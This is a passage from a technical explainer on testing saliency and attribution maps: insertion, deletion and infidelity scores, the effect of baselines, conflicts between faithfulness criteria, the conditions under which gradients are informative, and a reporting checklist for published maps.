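In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and decided whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell. They rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. For the model with the background bug, the median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method, and some people still recommended it. People may rely more on maps in tasks where they can't easily judge the predictions.

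A developer can test a repair in the same way by putting the original fault back, for instance by detaching the tensor again, and rerunning the test that now passes. If it still passes with the fault in place, its result is no evidence that the repair worked. Catching a planted bug is little evidence that a test would catch other kinds of bug, as the background and label experiments show.

### Insertion, deletion and infidelity

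Insertion and deletion scores test the ranking of the features, while infidelity tests the size of their attributions. The scores below are for the maps in the worked case and use the target logit. Infidelity needs attributions per unit of change, so the IG attributions are first divided by the change in each feature.

| Map (x₁, x₂) | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Infidelity, removing one feature (lower is better) | Infidelity, moving one feature by 0.01 (lower is better) |
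|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0, 0.5) | −5.8 | 162 | 0 |
| IG, five steps (21.6, 0.5) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.006 |
| IG, four steps (18, 0.5) | 5.8 | 0 | 0.004 |

Insertion and deletion tests detect the hidden gradient but not the integration error, because both IG maps rank x₁ first. Infidelity detects both problems when the perturbations remove whole features. With perturbations of 0.01, the gradient scores best, as expected.

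The replacement value can also change which method ranks first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking changed a lot with the replacement. They prove that this happens even in linear models. Replacing features with zero favors gradient × input and IG, while adding random noise favors the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

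The earlier investment example shows why. Gradient × input ranks the first investment higher, and setting that sum to zero reduces the capital more than setting the second to zero. If the same random sum is added to each investment instead, the capital changes more through the second, which the gradient ranks higher.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score builds up while the image is still unlike the training data. A map can therefore score well just by quickly making the image resemble the training data. None of the common replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of replacement for this reason, which is a sensible minimum.

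Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked such scores against known answers in *AttributionLab*. They set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counts the pixels of each color in an image and picks the most common foreground color. Designing only the data would not have been enough, because one network they trained on designed images was 100% accurate but ignored the objects in the center.

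They ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the known answers, and then by three scores based on changing the input. Sensitivity-N checks whether the attributions of random groups of pixels match the effect of removing them. The table gives the rank correlations with the true ranking:

| Response to unfamiliar colors | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
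| Unpredictable, as in a trained network | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the responses were unpredictable, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the truth. This is strong evidence against choosing a method by its insertion score alone, although the result comes from a hand-built color counter, which is very different from a trained classifier.

IG passed Zhang and colleagues' test only when its baseline was the exact background color, (20, 20, 20), and failed with a black baseline. The test's known answers are defined relative to that background, so IG failed partly because the black baseline compared the input with a different color. Zhang and colleagues also warn that passing in one artificial network doesn't show that a method works in others.

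Even a very high insertion score can be misleading. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimized maps directly for insertion. These maps scored best on every architecture tested, but they were fragmented, and the optimization could produce the target prediction even from an all-black image.

To find out whether the network used the same internal features for the high-scoring images as for the original photograph, they switched off the channels that supported the original prediction, one at a time, until its probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimized maps kept about 80% of their score, so the network was mostly using other features to reach the same prediction from the partly restored images. This check requires access to the network's internals, but it is a useful addition when a new method scores much higher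 than others on insertion.

Different scores can also contradict each other without any error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the selected features remain (less is better), and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when they are removed (more is better).

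The function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5x₃ outputs 1.5 at (1, 1, 1). Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 0.5 and keeping only x₃ lowers it by 1, so x₁ ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing x₁ doesn't change the output, because x₂ alone keeps the first term at 1. Removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.5, so x₃ ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of score should be justified by how people will use the explanation. For a hidden gradient, removing whole features is the natural choice because the question is about large changes. Someone looking for tiny changes that fool a classifier should use small steps.

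### When a gradient is informative

A correct and well-tested gradient may still reveal nothing about how the model behaves at other inputs. Suppose someone knows only the class of functions a model belongs to and its prediction at one point. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other points, it can rule out some set of predictions that was possible before.

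Gradients are provably uninformative when the class contains all differentiable functions. Any function in the class that makes the right prediction at a point can be changed in a tiny region around that point so that it has the reported gradient there. The region can be small enough to miss every point in the sample, so the predictions on the sample don't change. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't make it informative, and neither does reporting gradients at any finite number of points.

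Gradients become informative when there is also a limit on how fast they can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, then

|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · v| ≤ β‖v‖²/2

For the earlier ripple, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x), β is 400. The error is at most 0.0002 over a step of 0.001, but it could be as large as 2 over a step of 0.1, for which the gradient at x = 0 predicts a rise of 0.3.

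A ReLU network generally has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at the corners. Günther and colleagues show that it is enough to know the gradient is stable around the point in question. The scan along a short line gives some evidence of this but can't prove stability in every direction.

The theorem covers tabular data and concerns what someone can conclude with certainty without running the model. Developers can run the model and measure the effect of a change, so the theorem doesn't make gradients useless to them. Günther and colleagues consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code. They see the main problem in high-risk uses, where people expect to rely on an explanation. They also stress that an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful.

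### What to publish with a map

Readers who can't run the model need some of these measurements alongside the map. The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey is a good start. It asks for:

- the model and the exact output explained
- what counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling before display
- the baseline
- how the method represents a missing feature
- the path and number of steps, or the sampling scheme
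- which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies
- approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
- the result of at least one randomization test
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known failure modes that may apply

Stability scores need particular care because a blank map can score perfectly. The blank fp32 map in the worked case does so because it stays zero when the input changes slightly.

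None of the ten items asks for the number format, although it determined whether that map was blank. For gradient-based maps, it is worth adding:

- the number format, the hardware and the library version
- the smallest and largest raw values, and the logit margin
- the largest disagreement with finite differences, if the scores are meant to be derivatives
- the completeness residual and the change after doubling the steps, for IG
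- the effect of deleting the object, the brightest specks and a random area of the same size, with the replacement used
- the change in output at two or three step sizes, next to the change the gradient predicts

Most of this fits in a caption. For the worked case, it could read: "IG for the target logit (18.5, margin 17.8), computed in fp64 with baseline (0, 0) and four midpoint steps, attributes 18 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, with a residual of 0. Setting either input alone to zero lowers the logit by the amount attributed to it. The plain gradient, (0, 0.5), matches finite differences but is zero for x₁ because the logit is saturated in x₁."
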